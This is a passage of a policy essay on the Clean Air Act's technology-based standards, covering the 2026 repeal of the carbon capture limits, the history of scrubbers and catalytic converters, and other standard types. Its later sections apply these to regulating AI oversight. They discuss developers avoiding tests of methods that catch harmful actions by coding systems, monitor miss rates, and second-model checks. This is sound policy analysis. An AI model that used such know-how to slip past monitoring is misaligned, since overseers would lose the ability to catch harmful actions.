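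EPA gave three statutory grounds against 90 per cent capture. Menton (2026), in *Rescission Of Carbon Emissions Standards For Power Plants*, a blog post sympathetic to the repeal, quotes the agency as finding that it "has not been adequately demonstrated", that its costs "are not reasonable" and that the resulting limit "is not achievable". In its fact sheet, EPA raises more practical objections to unrealistic timelines, unreasonable costs and the early retirement of many plants. It also argues that the 2024 rule pursued the same shift in generation that the Supreme Court had rejected in *West Virginia*. The fact sheet does not repeat the argument about review cycles.

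A court could reject some of these grounds and still uphold the repeal. For example, it could find that Boundary Dam had demonstrated the system but that pipelines could not reach enough plants by 2032. If the court rejected all the technical findings, the cost finding might be enough by itself.

In 2024, EPA subtracted the tax credit for storing carbon dioxide from a plant's costs. The agency now counts Americans' savings on those credits as a benefit of the repeal. Neither figure is dishonest, because the credit makes capture cheaper for a power company and costs the Treasury money. The statute refers to the "cost of achieving such reduction" without specifying whose cost.

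EPA's headline saving of up to $310 billion depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. GAO reports that EPA's analysis put the present value at $160 billion with a 3 per cent discount rate. EPA expects the repeal of all the remaining limits to save only $370 million over twenty years, so nearly all the expense lay in the provisions it has already repealed.

Since 2015 EPA has required new coal plants to meet a limit based on partial capture, roughly 16 to 23 per cent depending on the coal. The 2026 rule left that limit in place, but EPA has proposed to remove it along with the other remaining limits on the ground that it has no authority to regulate these emissions. EPA can consistently say that 20 per cent capture is demonstrated and 90 per cent is not. But that makes it harder to describe capture in general as unproven, and it raises the question of why EPA did not look for an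 intermediate level for existing plants.

### Developing a technology or deploying it

West Virginia and its allies had already made most of the case for repeal in court. State of West Virginia, et al.'s *Opening Brief of Petitioners* (2024) asked the D.C. Circuit to set aside the 2024 rule. The challengers argued that no power plant had met the limit EPA wanted to apply nationwide, and that the agency had combined partial successes at different sites and treated them as one complete success.

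Power companies put more emphasis on the deadline. When EPA issued the rule, the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said that capture was not ready for use across the whole economy and that companies did not have time to permit, finance and build what they needed by 2032. *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the institute supported the repeal of the capture-based standards. Outside the industry, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market solutions to climate change, also concluded that EPA had been wrong to choose carbon capture as the best system, and expected the rule to cost more than the agency had estimated.

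Clean Air Task Force and Natural Resources Defense Council (2025) filed a joint comment against the alternative proposal in August 2025. They mainly argue, as does the Sabin Center, that EPA confuses developing a technology with deploying it. Development means finding out how to make a technology work, while deployment means ordering working equipment, getting permits, laying pipes and drilling wells. The fact that a plant needs seven years for deployment does not show that the technology needs further development. NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* called the technical and legal analysis behind the repeal unsound and predicted that it would not survive in court.

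The distinction is sound, and the long lead time in the 1997 rule on hospital incinerators is consistent with it. If years of construction counted against a technology, EPA could never base a limit on anything large. The argument also shows a weakness in the phrase "scale and pace", because a shortage of pipelines in 2026 is little evidence of whether a capture plant works.

Even if the remaining work is called deployment, it is not all routine. Going from treating a third of a large unit's exhaust to treating all of it, and from frequent stoppages to very few, is partly an engineering problem that someone still has to solve. Slow deployment can also defeat a limit even when the technology is fully developed, because the limit has to be achievable by the date EPA sets. For example, a coal plant whose absorber works perfectly will still miss its limit if it has no pipeline to carry the captured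 carbon dioxide away.

Given the evidence from the two plants, EPA's 2024 finding that carbon capture is a demonstrated system seems defensible under the court's older cases, which required reasonable reliability, not perfection. Its finding that every long-lived coal plant could average 90 per cent capture from January 2032 is much easier to challenge. The repeal's strongest arguments are against that percentage and deadline, but they would support a lower percentage or a later date at least as well as they support having no limit. The two environmental groups' distinction matters most for these arguments.

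SEJ's *Trump's Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) notes that, in the litigation, the administration will probably criticise a technology it has at other times promoted and subsidised. Congress kept the 45Q credit in its July 2025 tax law and raised the rate for carbon dioxide used in oil fields. The subsidy and the criticism are legally consistent. A government may subsidise a technology because it is not yet ready to require it, which is roughly what the 2005 Act assumes.

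### What *Loper Bright* changes

Before *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, EPA could have defended either reading of "adequately demonstrated" as a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since.

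This means the EPA cannot require courts to defer to either its forward-looking reading from 2024 or its review-cycle test from 2025. Fifty years of D.C. Circuit decisions supported the 2024 reading. The 2025 reading first appeared 55 years after the statute, so courts will give it little weight for its age or consistency.

Courts treat technical judgments differently. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and that a court should then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. As Adler and Schwartz argue, the words "the Administrator determines" look like such a grant. So a judge would decide without deference whether "demonstrated" can include a system that has run at only one or two plants, but would give EPA more room to judge whether Boundary Dam's record is good enough.

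If the evidence is mixed, the statute may allow either conclusion, so a court could have upheld the 2024 finding and could also uphold its reversal. But an agency that changes its mind has to admit it and give good reasons, and under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) it must give a more detailed explanation when its new findings contradict the facts it relied on before. EPA will have to explain why the outages at Boundary Dam, which it knew about in 2024, outweigh evidence it considered sufficient then. EPA could explain the change by interpreting "demonstrated" differently, but courts would not defer to that interpretation.

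### The litigation

The courts never ruled on the merits of the 2024 rule. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, and the Supreme Court did the same in October 2024. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the challengers had a strong likelihood of success on at least some of their claims but would not have to start compliance work until June 2025. The D.C. Circuit heard argument in December 2024, then paused the case when the new administration asked for time to reconsider the rule.

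On 17 September 2026, the day the repeal appeared in the Federal Register, the American Lung Association, the Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and three other groups challenged it in the D.C. Circuit in *American Lung Association v. EPA*. They argue that EPA could not withdraw the limits without replacing them (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit*). On 1 October, a coalition of cities and 21 states also sued (Sorg, 2026, *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*). The coalition also raises the question of whether EPA has left a gap for certain existing gas plants, which the 2024 rule had not covered. The court had not ruled by 3 November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*), and the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November.

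The companion proposal could make the argument about carbon capture irrelevant. EPA proposes to find that section 111 does not authorize it to regulate power plant emissions to address global climate change. It reasons that the link between American power plants and harm is too uncertain and remote, and that eliminating all their carbon dioxide would have no meaningful effect on the climate. The proposal follows a February 2026 rule in which EPA (2026) said it lacked the same authority over new cars and trucks. EPA held hearings on 1 and 2 October, and *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) gives 2 November as the end of the comment period.

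The two actions differ in how easily a later government could undo them. If the court upholds only the September repeal, a future EPA could use better data from new capture plants to set a limit again. If it upholds a finding that EPA has no authority, even strong evidence about carbon capture would not let a future EPA do so. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) reports that the action could bind future administrations in this way. The vehicle case will probably be decided first. Mondaq's *Trump's EPA Abandons Climate Action* expected an initial decision in that case in 2027 and perhaps a final one from the Supreme Court in 2028.

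## Did these standards spread and improve pollution controls?

Sulphur dioxide scrubbers and catalytic converters spread quickly after the federal government set limits that were hard to meet without them, and both later improved. But the limits gave power companies a reason to keep old plants running, and inventors lost interest in some other ways of cutting pollution. A standard based on demonstrated controls can also discourage companies from demonstrating new ones. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back emission controls.

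### Scrubbers after 1971

Some London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but only three commercial units were running at American power plants in 1971, when EPA set its first limits for new plants. American utilities had 19 units by 1974, 29 by 1977 and 46 by the end of 1978, with about 100 more planned or under construction. The figures from 1974 onward come from *Brief for Amicus Curiae Professor Rachel Rothschild in Support of Respondents* (2024), which she filed in defence of EPA's carbon dioxide rule. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen over the 1970s, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005).

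Early scrubbers were unreliable. Chemicals corroded them and left deposits that blocked them, and crews sometimes had to shut a unit down after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies usually left scrubbers to their boiler operators at first, but in the 1980s more companies hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of this experience at 88 American plants. Each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising them fell by 17 per cent. The projected cost of building a standard scrubber fell by half over twenty years. By 1989 the best new systems removed 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, whereas EPA had struggled to justify 92 per cent in *Sierra Club v. Costle*.

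The timing of inventions suggests that regulation caused much of this. Inventors filed no more than four American patents a year on sulphur dioxide control until the late 1960s, but at least 76 in every year after 1970. Federal agencies had funded research since the 1950s, so funding alone had not attracted many inventors. For patents granted from 1975 onwards, Taylor and colleagues found that the timing of laws and rules, including one failed bill, explained 64 per cent of the variation in filings, while public research spending explained almost none. The failed bill, on acid rain, coincided with a peak in filings in 1988, when companies expected Congress to act.

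The 64 per cent figure may overstate the effect of regulation, because the researchers had to decide in which years inventors were responding to a rule. The same method explained only 39 per cent with a broader set of patents. Section 111 was also only one source of the demand, since the 1970 Act made states control pollution from existing plants as well.

Public research also contributed to the development of scrubbers. After issuing the rule, the government paid for much of the evidence that they could work well. From 1972, EPA funded three prototypes at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Shawnee plant. Taylor and colleagues call these prototypes key to the technology now in use around the world. EPA's spending on sulphur dioxide research peaked in 1975, partly because the agency was unsure that its limit would survive repeated court challenges.

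The economist David Popp studied the effect of new patents at individual plants in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001). He found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, with little evidence that they made scrubbers remove more pollution. Patents from the 1990s, when power companies could trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, did improve removal. This is probably because a plant gained nothing by removing more than a fixed limit required, but under trading it could sell the permits it no longer needed. Popp's result is consistent with the rise to 95 per cent by 1989 if that rise came mostly from operating experience and unpatented design changes.

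### Catalytic converters

Congress set the car limits itself, so their history is evidence about strict standards in general. The 1970 law required 90 per cent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975 and in nitrogen oxides by 1976 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Two months after the D.C. Circuit's decision in *International Harvester*, EPA gave the manufacturers an extra year and set weaker interim limits, *Time* reported. More postponements followed. In 1977 Congress moved the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide target from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

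The interim limits were still strict enough to bring converters into general use. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), no new cars had catalysts in 1974, but about 81 per cent of those sold in 1975 had an oxidising catalyst, which burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. By 1981, 69 per cent of new cars had fuel injection or a three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers had met the weaker limits of 1968 to 1974 mostly by adjusting their engines. Some of these adjustments made cars drive worse and use more fuel, so owners tampered with them.

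Catalytic converters also depended on the oil industry. Lead in petrol damaged the catalyst, so EPA had to make sure drivers could buy unleaded fuel. Carbon capture similarly depends on pipelines, but adding an unleaded pump to a filling station is much easier than building a pipeline.

Rothschild cites David Gerard and Lester Lave's *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (2005) for the conclusion that the standards produced two new emission controls after decades of stagnation and resistance from industry. General Motors and Ford invested heavily, but in a passage Hudson quotes in *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave suggest that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that EPA would enforce the law. Chrysler had some reason for doubt, since EPA's main sanction was to keep a company's cars off the market, and few governments would want to close a manufacturer with so many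 workers.

Carlson (2026) writes in *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* that cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970. Later, stricter limits account for part of that improvement, but the 1970 law shows that a standard can produce a new technology even when the industry misses the deadline. It also shows a risk of this approach, because each postponement of the deadline rewarded companies that had expected one.

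### Old plants and high-sulphur coal

A strict limit on new plants can keep old ones running longer, as EPA predicted in 1979. Suppose an old power plant costs $45 per megawatt-hour to keep running and a new one would cost $43 without a scrubber, so the owner has a reason to replace the old plant. If a scrubber adds $7, the new plant costs $50, and the owner will keep the old one until repairs push its cost above that. Until then, the old plant may emit many times as much sulphur dioxide as its replacement would have.

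After EPA tightened the limit in 1979, power companies bought fewer scrubbers than the government had expected. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to rely on existing plants and avoid modifications large enough to bring them under the new rule. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged plant construction. In 1990, Congress addressed the old plants directly by creating a trading programme that covered 261 existing generating units from 1995 and about 2,500 from 2000.

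In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that coal politics had made the problem worse. EPA's 1971 limit allowed 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A company could meet it without a scrubber by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from the West. In 1977 Congress also required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise produce. Coal that produced 1.0 pound had met the old limit without treatment, but under the 1979 rule a new plant burning it had to remove 70 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Once every new plant needed a scrubber, companies had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from far away.

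Ackerman and Hassler blamed an alliance between environmental groups, which wanted scrubbers on every new plant, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who wanted to keep their customers. They thought utilities ended up spending a great deal of money cleaning the exhaust from coal that was already fairly clean, while the extra cost of new plants kept dirtier ones open.

This criticism applies mainly to the percentage requirement, which EPA's variable rule softened and Congress dropped in 1990, and less to basing a limit on a demonstrated control. But the episode shows that companies outside the regulated industry may lobby for a standard because it protects their sales.

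### Flexibility and lock-in

The *Stanford Law Review* published a debate on technology-based standards in 1985. Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued in *Reforming Environmental Law* that uniform standards waste money because they require similar controls at plants with very different costs and in places with very different pollution problems. They also thought such standards gave companies little reason to invent better controls than the approved one. They preferred that the government limit total pollution and let companies trade permits.

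Howard Latin defended uniform standards in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*. He thought critics were comparing real standards with an imaginary alternative in which regulators had all the information they needed. A regulator that tailors its rules to each place has to estimate local harms and costs, and companies can dispute every estimate. Uniform rules are cruder, but an agency can write, defend and enforce them with less information.

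Permit trading can be cheaper than requiring the same cut from every plant. Suppose two plants emit 100 tons each and the government wants to halve the total. The first plant can remove pollution for $200 a ton and the second for $1,000. If each removes 50 tons, the total cost is $60,000. If the first removes 80 tons and sells permits for 30 tons to the second, which then removes only 20, the total cost is $36,000.

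Trading's effect on innovation is less clear. The first plant now has a reason to find ways to remove more than 50 tons, but the second has less reason to improve at all. Taylor and colleagues take this objection from the legal scholar David Driesen. After 1990 power companies mostly complied by burning lower-sulphur coal at many plants and putting scrubbers on a few. Scrubber makers sold fewer systems than they had expected and cut their research. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the record does not show that trading is better at inducing innovation, because most of the gains in scrubber cost and performance came earlier. Popp's finding about removal rates is the best evidence that trading is better. Ackerman and Stewart have the stronger case when cheap controls already exist, but Latin does when an industry still has to develop them.

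Section 111 lets companies meet a limit with any method, but an owner who tries something new risks missing the limit, while there is already evidence that the control EPA studied works. A limit can also be too strict for some methods to meet. The number of patents for removing sulphur from coal before burning it grew rapidly in the early 1970s but fell steeply after 1979. Commercial methods removed less than 30 per cent of the sulphur, so they could no longer satisfy the rule for new plants by themselves.

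It is hard to say whether that was a loss, because inventors may have abandoned a method that would have improved or may have sensibly moved to more promising ones. The 1979 rule also encouraged work on dry scrubbers, so it did not lock the industry into a single technology. But wet systems still made up about 87 per cent of the world's scrubber capacity around 2000.

### Who gains by proving that a control works?

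A successful demonstration of a pollution control can hurt a company that would then have to pay for it. In the 1950s, according to the National Research Council, a Los Angeles official wanted to require emission controls on new cars. The county's lawyers told him he could not do so until somebody had perfected "a satisfactory device" and put it on the market. Under that rule, carmakers could avoid an obligation by not producing a device.

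The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It accused them of hindering the development of emission controls as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*. Fifteen states made similar accusations the next year. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleged that the companies had agreed to install controls only on a common date, to assess outsiders' patents jointly and to restrict publicity about their research. For example, the states said that the carmakers could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a valve that returns leaking fuel vapour from the crankcase to the engine, but that they agreed to wait until 1963 even though some were willing to install it sooner.

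No court decided whether any of this was true. The companies settled the federal case in October 1969 without admitting that they had broken the law. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) explains that courts later dismissed the suits by states and cities because antitrust law did not provide the remedies they wanted, such as fitting controls to older cars.

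The alleged agreement makes sense as a response to competition. A carmaker gained little by keeping quiet about a working device if a rival then showed regulators a similar one, so all of them had to stay silent. Even if they did, an outside supplier could still show regulators a device. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that in 1964 California approved four exhaust devices from companies that did not make cars, which made such controls compulsory from 1966. The carmakers then changed course and offered their own controls. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader attributes this to the risk of having to buy the outsiders' devices, which is plausible, though Nader was a longstanding critic of the industry.

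Suppliers have the opposite incentive because a requirement creates their market. A scrubber produces nothing that a power company can sell, so power companies had little reason to buy one before 1970. Rothschild writes that they were reluctant even to fund the development of scrubbers without some sign that the government would require them. During the 1970s the coal industry spent ten times as much on studies of acid rain as on developing scrubbers. Suppliers had a strong incentive to prove that scrubbers worked, but also to exaggerate.

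A regulated company that has paid for a control may also want it to be required, because its competitors would then have to pay too. In the early 1970s, Ford had an apparent lead over General Motors and could have lost that advantage if EPA relaxed the car standards. So the company with the best evidence about a control may try to hide that evidence before investing in the control and publicise it afterwards.

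### The choice facing a frontier developer

The same change of incentive could affect an AI company. Suppose a frontier developer has a promising method for catching harmful actions by its coding system, and running the method on all its products would cost $40 million a year. If the developer does not use the method, and publishing good results would raise the chance of a legal requirement by 25 percentage points, publishing has an expected cost of $10 million a year. A requirement would add nothing to the developer's costs if it already used the method on all its products. In that case, it may want to publish and lobby for a rule if matching the method would cost a rival $60 million.

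The developer can skip the most informative test, so it may not need to hide anything. Managers might learn from a small trial whether a method is useful in one product, but a legal requirement would need stronger evidence, such as the miss rate and false alarm rate across many kinds of work. If the developer stops after the trial, it avoids producing that evidence, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary decision to save money. A full test might also show that the present safeguards are poor, which could be awkward in a later lawsuit.

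Developers have other incentives to test oversight methods. Unlike a scrubber, an oversight method can improve the product, since a bank will pay more for a coding system that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Researchers may want to publish, and customers may ask for evidence. These incentives are strongest for methods that protect the customer, so developers are most likely to leave untested the methods that mainly protect other people, or that slow the system down and make it refuse some legitimate requests.

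Independent suppliers and universities could provide some of the missing evidence, but they would find it harder than scrubber makers did. A scrubber maker needed one willing power company or a place at a government test site such as Shawnee. An outside group can test an oversight method on a publicly downloadable model, but the result may not hold for a developer's most capable system. The developer controls access to that system and may favor groups whose methods it already likes.

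Agreements between AI developers could help or harm oversight. In the carmakers' case, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing controls or to refrain from making individual statements to regulators, but it allowed otherwise lawful joint research. AI developers could similarly share the cost of testing an oversight method while each decides alone when to adopt it and what to tell the government. But antitrust law would not stop a single developer from keeping its results to itself.

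A regulator can depend less on companies' choices by producing evidence itself. EPA did this with the prototypes at Shawnee. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency also made its own assessments, between 1972 and 1975, of whether carmakers could meet their limits. To do the same for AI, a public laboratory would need access to the most capable models and would need staff who could run them. Legislators could also copy the 2005 restriction on government-funded coal projects by providing that one developer's voluntary test cannot by itself create an obligation. That would make testing less risky for the developer, but a regulator might then have to wait for a second demonstration that no other company wants to provide.

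## What other kinds of technology standard does the Act use?

To set an ordinary section 111 limit, EPA must measure what plants emit and show that a known control will let the whole class comply. The Clean Air Act has other kinds of standard for situations where that is difficult, or where Congress wanted a stricter result. EPA can prescribe equipment or procedures, excuse a company that is trying out a new control, or tie a limit to what the best plants already achieve. Permit officials can also set limits plant by plant. Each approach requires different proof and would ease a different problem in AI oversight.

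### Prescribing equipment or procedures

EPA's first asbestos rule prescribed work procedures because the agency could not regulate emissions directly. In 1971, EPA proposed to ban all visible asbestos emissions when contractors demolished large buildings. Industry persuaded EPA that this would make demolition impossible, because some dust always escapes, and nobody could measure how much. The final rule, issued in 1973, instead required contractors to wet asbestos insulation and fireproofing before demolishing a building.

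The government prosecuted a demolition company for allegedly ignoring these procedures in Detroit. The criminal charge required a violation of an "emission standard". In *Adamo Wrecking v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the asbestos rule was not one. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress had told EPA to set these standards at a "level" that would protect health, which implied a quantity. EPA could not turn a list of procedures into an emission standard by calling it one. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens replied that asbestos emissions could not be measured, so on this reading Congress had given EPA an impossible task.

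The case arose under section 112, which covers hazardous pollutants. Congress had solved most of the problem before the Court's decision by authorising work practice standards in 1977, under both section 111 and section 112, where a numerical limit is not feasible. Rehnquist treated this as further evidence that the two kinds of standard were different. EPA reinstated the asbestos procedures in 1984.

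Section 111(h) allows EPA to prescribe equipment or procedures when a plant cannot, or legally may not, send the pollutant through a stack or duct built to emit or capture it, or when technological or economic obstacles make measurement impracticable for a class of plants. EPA must still find that the equipment or procedure reflects the best adequately demonstrated system, taking cost into account, but it does not have to derive a numerical limit from that system and show that plants can achieve it. When a numerical limit becomes feasible, EPA must switch to one.

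EPA must also accept an alternative if anyone proves that it reduces emissions by at least as much as the standard does. This may be hard to prove, because it requires comparing two amounts of pollution that EPA has called impracticable to measure. A contractor with a new way of controlling asbestos dust, for example, might have to rely on small-scale trials or engineering calculations.

Judges have since explained what "not feasible" means in cases about section 112, which defines the term in much the same way. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule for kilns that make ceramics such as tiles and toilets. EPA had required some of the kilns to burn clean fuels, saying it had no data to calculate an emissions limit. The court struck down this requirement because EPA had found only that it lacked measurements, not that taking them would be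 impracticable. Those kilns already burned clean fuels, so the requirement would not have reduced their emissions.

EPA had a better case for industrial boilers, which can take hours to heat up or cool down. It set no numerical limits for these periods because emission tests generally assume steady running. Its 2011 rule only required operators to follow the manufacturer's advice on keeping these periods short. By 2015 EPA required clean fuels during start-up, a written plan that the public could inspect, and records of fuel use, boiler conditions and the operation of pollution controls. Operators had to switch most controls on "as expeditiously as possible". Those who chose a shorter start-up period had lighter record-keeping requirements, which encouraged owners of boilers that start quickly to identify themselves.

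In *Sierra Club v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2018), Judge Pillard upheld these requirements. She held that EPA needed to find measurement impracticable only for the class of boilers as a whole, not for every boiler throughout its start-up. The Sierra Club argued that the rule was as empty as one the court had rejected in 2008, which told companies to follow good practice for minimising emissions. Pillard disagreed, partly because regulators and outsiders could use the plans and records to check what operators had done.

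The same decision also dealt with the use of a proxy for pollutants that are hard to measure. EPA had limited carbon monoxide as a proxy for a group of organic pollutants, since incomplete burning produces both. The court had accepted that link in 2016. But EPA had loosened some of the carbon monoxide limits to 130 parts per million, reasoning that lower limits would not reduce the organic pollutants further. Its evidence was formaldehyde measurements that it had itself called unreliable at such low levels, so Pillard sent those limits back to the agency. A regulator that uses a proxy therefore has to know the range over which the proxy tracks the harm.

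In an AI law, work practice standards would help most with outcomes that nobody can measure. Legislators could require a second model to check every change to a bank's payment software without specifying what share of the faults it must catch. The loss of rigour would be serious, because a developer could follow the procedure perfectly while the checks caught almost nothing. The 2007 ruling suggests limiting these standards to cases where the regulator can show that measuring the failures is impracticable, not just that nobody has done it.

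### Letting a company try something unproven

A company that wants a temporary waiver under section 111(j) needs the consent of the state's governor and must show that its new control will not create an unreasonable risk to health or safety. If the control fails, EPA must give the company as much time as it needs, up to three years, to comply in another way.

EPA's *Amendment and Innovative Technology Waiver for New Source Performance Standards* (1985) granted a waiver to Owens-Illinois for a pulp mill in Georgia. The company wanted to install a new heating system on a digester, the vessel that cooks wood into pulp. It expected the system to achieve the required reduction in sulphur compounds at lower cost. EPA let the digester emit 0.02 pounds per ton of pulp, double the limit that would apply afterwards, until the end of 1986 at the latest. Owens-Illinois had to test emissions before and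 after the change and report every six months. Laboratory analysis suggested that some of the pollution might move to the mill's evaporators, so EPA prohibited any increase there.

In 1983 and 1985, EPA granted similar waivers to General Motors, Honda, Nissan, Chrysler and Ford, which were developing a two-layer paint finish for vehicles. The ordinary limit for their plants was 1.47 kilograms of volatile organic compounds per litre of paint solids. For the new finish, EPA set interim limits plant by plant, such as 1.7 kilograms at a Chrysler plant and 3.1 at a Honda plant. Other topcoats still had to meet the ordinary limit. EPA gave waivers to five manufacturers to try one kind of finish, which suggests that it did not apply the statute's cap on the number of waivers very strictly.

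Companies made little use of waivers at first. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) cites a study for the Commerce Department that found only five applications under section 111(j) by January 1980. EPA had not yet approved any of them. Applicants had to show that a control would work effectively even though it was not adequately demonstrated, and EPA had given no guidance on how much evidence would satisfy both conditions. EPA's enforcement office ran the programme and interpreted it narrowly because it feared that companies would use waivers to delay compliance.

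In November 1977, a Pennsylvania power company applied to use an advanced method of cleaning coal instead of a scrubber at its Homer City plant. EPA took several years to decide that the method was innovative enough. The plant then cut its sulphur dioxide from more than 3.0 pounds per million British thermal units to 1.4, but did not reach the required 1.2 by the deadline. EPA imposed no penalty, because the company had made an honest effort and the method was expected to cost less than a scrubber and use less energy. Ashford and colleagues recommend this kind of leniency because companies will not experiment if they expect heavy fines for failing. They would combine it with strict monitoring, since it could also attract companies that only want a delay.

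EPA wrote a clearer test in 1984 for a similar waiver under the Clean Water Act. A technology counted as innovative until a commercial plant in the applicant's industry had run it successfully at full scale for a full operating cycle. An applicant can check whether a plant has done this, but under section 111(j) the applicant has to guess how EPA will judge the evidence.

Waivers could keep an AI law from locking in one oversight method while researchers develop better ones. A developer could try a replacement under an interim limit and report the results, giving the regulator evidence for its next standard. But people would be less protected if the trial went badly, and most of the evidence would come from a company that wanted permission to continue. The regulator would also have to decide quickly. If it took as long as EPA did over Homer City, the developer might retire the model before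 the trial began.

### Matching the best existing plants

For hazardous air pollutants, section 112 bases limits on what plants have already achieved. Until 1990 it required EPA to base them on health risk, but EPA had trouble doing so, and Congress switched to limits based on technology. EPA now first calculates a minimum standard, or floor, for each category of source. A new plant must do at least as well as the best controlled similar source. For existing plants, as the D.C. Circuit (2011) summarised the rule, the floor is the average performance of the best 12 per cent for which EPA has data, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. EPA then considers whether plants could do better than the floor at an acceptable cost, but it cannot weaken the floor because of cost.

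EPA tried to weaken the floor in its rule for brick kilns by leaving the best-controlled kilns out of the calculation, because other kilns could not easily install the same equipment. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in the 2007 kiln case, holding that the floor must reflect what the best kilns achieved, whether or not others could match it. Low emissions counted even if a kiln achieved them by luck, such as by being near a source of cleaner clay. EPA could allow for ordinary variation in the best kilns' emissions, but it could not assume without evidence that those emissions varied as much as those of the worst kilns using the same control.

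EPA therefore needs reliable measurements from the leading plants but, unlike in the lime case under section 111, it does not have to explain why the results would apply to the rest of the industry. Some plants may then face a limit they cannot meet at a reasonable cost. Judge Stephen Williams noted in a concurring opinion that a floor based on what plants had "achieved" could be stricter than one based on what was "achievable". He suggested that EPA could avoid this by dividing industries into narrower subcategories.

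The floor for existing plants becomes much less selective in a small industry.

| Plants in the category | Plants that set the floor | Share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 29 | 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% |

Suppose an industry has six firms with one plant each. Twelve per cent of six plants is less than one plant, but the rule for small categories requires EPA to average the emissions of the best five. If the plants emit 2, 4, 6, 10, 18 and 50 units for the same output, the floor is 8 units. Three plants already comply and three must improve. A floor based on the best plant alone would be 2 units.

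A weak performer can also loosen the floor. If the fifth plant's emissions rose from 18 units to 38, the average of the best five would rise from 8 to 12. The plant that emits 10 units would then comply without cutting its emissions.

If the same figures were the percentages of harmful actions that six AI developers' oversight methods missed, existing systems could miss at most 8 per cent and new ones at most 2 per cent. A regulator with only a few firms to study could set a minimum standard this way, using their results without predicting what anyone else could do. But the minimum would be close to ordinary practice, and if all six methods missed half of the harmful actions, it would allow a miss rate of 50 per cent. The law would also have to define a source. If each developer ran six systems and each counted as a source, there would be 36 sources, and the best 12 per cent would be four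 or five systems that might all belong to one company.

### Deciding permit by permit

In areas where the air already meets national standards, large new plants and large existing plants that make major changes need a permit based on the "best available control technology". Section 169 of the Act defines this as a limit reflecting the greatest reduction that the permitting authority, usually a state agency, finds achievable for that plant. The authority decides "on a case-by-case basis" and considers energy, environmental and economic effects. The limit may not be weaker than any section 111 standard that applies to the plant.

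Officials usually follow a method that EPA introduced in the late 1980s. They list the available controls, discard any that would not work at the plant, and rank the rest by how much pollution they remove. The applicant must match the top-ranked control unless its costs or side effects justify moving to the next. A control that already runs at a similar plant normally counts as feasible. For a newer control, officials ask whether the applicant can buy it and could reasonably expect it to work at this plant. They do not have to show that it would work across an industry.

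This gives a company room to bargain, as in *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004). The operator of a zinc mine wanted to add a diesel generator. State officials first favoured catalytic reduction, which would cut the generator's nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 per cent, but then accepted a cheaper control that would cut them by 30 per cent. They cited the mine's importance to the local economy, although the company had declined to supply financial data that might have shown whether it could afford catalytic reduction. EPA blocked construction, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so by five votes to four.

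Case-by-case decisions would suit AI systems that differ widely. Officials could require one oversight method for a bank's coding system and another for a system that gives medical advice, without proving that either method works everywhere. But they would have less evidence for each decision than EPA gathers for a national rule, and much of it would come from the developer. Two similar systems could also end up with very different requirements because one company negotiated better. Under the Clean Air Act, a case-by-case limit can't be weaker than any applicable section 111 limit. An AI law would need a similar minimum, and the regulator would have to support it with evidence from more than one system.

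## Does any AI law contain a comparable requirement?

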